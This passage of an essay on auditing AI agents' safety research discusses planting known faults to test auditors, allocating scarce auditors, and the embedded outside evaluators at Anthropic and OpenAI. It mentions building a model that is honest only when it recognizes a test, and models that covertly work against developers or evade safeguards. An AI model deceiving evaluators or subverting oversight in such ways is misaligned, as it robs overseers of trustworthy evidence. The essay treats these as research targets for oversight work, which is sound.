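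The result also depends on which faults the laboratory plants. Luo and colleagues' first auditor was much better at catching easy benchmarks than selection by test score, so a laboratory that planted mostly easy benchmarks would overestimate how well its auditor catches faults overall.

Ideally, the laboratory would plant each fault at the start of a project, for example by giving the agent a broken scoring script. The agent would then finish the work, so the whole paper would be consistent with the fault. Fifty such projects would cost about $56,000 at FARS prices. The laboratory would have to keep a list of these projects and withdraw them afterward so that no other agent builds on them.

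Researchers can plant even some faults of interpretation this way. They could train a small model to be honest only when it recognizes a test, ask an agent to study it, and see whether the auditor accepts a paper that calls the model honest. Having made the model, they would know the right answer. But this measures how well the auditor catches a known kind of fault in a model built to have it. Researchers can't plant errors that nobody has thought of, so s will remain a guess for those errors, which matter most.

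### Where to send the auditors

A laboratory with too few auditors has three main options, which it can combine. It can check a random sample of results, check every result that a deployment decision depends on, or produce less research.

Suppose agents write 3,500 papers a year, 1% of them are flawed, and the decision to deploy a new model rests on 100 of them. If those 100 are typical, there is a 63% chance that at least one is flawed. Suppose also that auditors have time to check 100 papers and catch 78% of the flaws in the papers they check.

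If they choose at random, they will check only about three of the papers the decision depends on, and the 63% will hardly change. If they check exactly the papers the decision depends on, and the laboratory drops or repairs whatever fails, the chance that a flawed one remains drops to about 20% for the same amount of work. With an error rate of 28%, though, about six flawed papers would still be among the 100.

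The papers behind a decision may also be worse than average, because people and agents tend to pick results that look good. In the ten-failures study, each winner was the best of about 150 methods, and auditing all of them in full would take 1,500 hours per run. A laboratory that only needs the winner can audit just that method in ten hours, then train and score it again to see how much of its original score was luck.

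Checking only the important results requires someone to know which ones are important, and this is hard when fifty papers depend on one metric from another paper. It also reveals little about the other results, which the next decision may depend on. By contrast, a hundred random audits that found no faults would show that fewer than about 4% of all results contain the kinds of fault the auditors can catch.

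Slower production makes either kind of check easier. If FARS wrote six papers a day instead of ten, a group like its 55 volunteers could give each paper two reviews. Slowing down doesn't make any single paper more reliable, but the laboratory could use the spare computing power for broader experiments. However, safety research would take longer and could fall behind work on making AI more capable, which worries Carlsmith.

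It seems sensible for a laboratory to audit the results behind each decision first, keep auditing a small random sample to find problems that others miss, and slow down when auditors can't keep up with the results behind its decisions. A laboratory gains little safety from adding papers to its safety assessment faster than anyone can audit them.

### Outsiders inside the laboratories

AI companies' own staff could do this auditing, but they work for the company that wants to deploy the model. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators a place inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

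The case for placing evaluators inside AI companies is similar to the case for an artifact-level audit. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests can't catch problems that arise earlier in development or that depend on a company's procedures. Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI models, has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work, but the argument seems right and also applies to research papers.

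Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. METR's six-person team has company laptops, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's staff may talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

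METR can publish its assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These are good terms for an auditor. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit with a lower level of access, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes anything.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal authority, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

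OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with four organizations, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

| Assessor | Assignment at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
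| Goodfire | Analyze models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs on its models after their main training |

The assessors can get model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and conversations with the researchers responsible, but only as far as OpenAI thinks each assessment needs them. Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. That looks correct, since an employee can investigate a surprise outside the original assignment more easily than an assessor limited to approved material.

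Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) confirms that Apollo's access has limits, though OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may explain them publicly. This helps readers of its reports, because an auditor who never saw the failed runs, for example, can at least tell them so.

### Does any of this reach the research?

Transluce's assignment comes closest, because an outsider who finds a gap in OpenAI's alignment evaluations helps with the faults that logs can't reveal. If agents improve models against those evaluations, such a gap could mislead every study that relies on them. Apollo Research will also examine whether evaluations can bring out a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or its successors'. Apollo's main concern is deliberate subversion, though, and an honest agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from a poor test.

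METR could also use its access at Anthropic to examine the research. Its staff can ask the people who run the agents what went wrong, and could in principle ask for the logs of a particular study. But its task is to assess Anthropic's risks and safety practices, which covers much more than research papers.

ITPro and Infobae do not mention any assignment to check a random sample of agents' research results against their artifacts, or to plant errors and count how many the assessors miss. As of December 2026, then, outsiders have better access to the laboratories than ever, but nobody has announced the kind of outside audit that delegation would need.

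The teams are also small. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, or about 4,200 working hours. If they did nothing else, they could review about 420 papers twice, at five hours per review. That would cover one sample of 385, but they have four other questions to answer.

OpenAI has also called for developers to make a safety case before a frontier training run continues. This written argument could help auditors a good deal, because they could see which results the decision rests on and start there. It would help less if agents had produced both the research and the argument and nobody had checked what they left out.

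A legal auditing requirement takes effect in Illinois in 2028, the year OpenAI hopes to have its automated AI researcher. How useful it is for checking delegated research will depend on what auditors must examine. If they check only whether a company followed its own safety procedures, a company could pass by running every required honesty test, even if an AI agent had misjudged what those tests measure.
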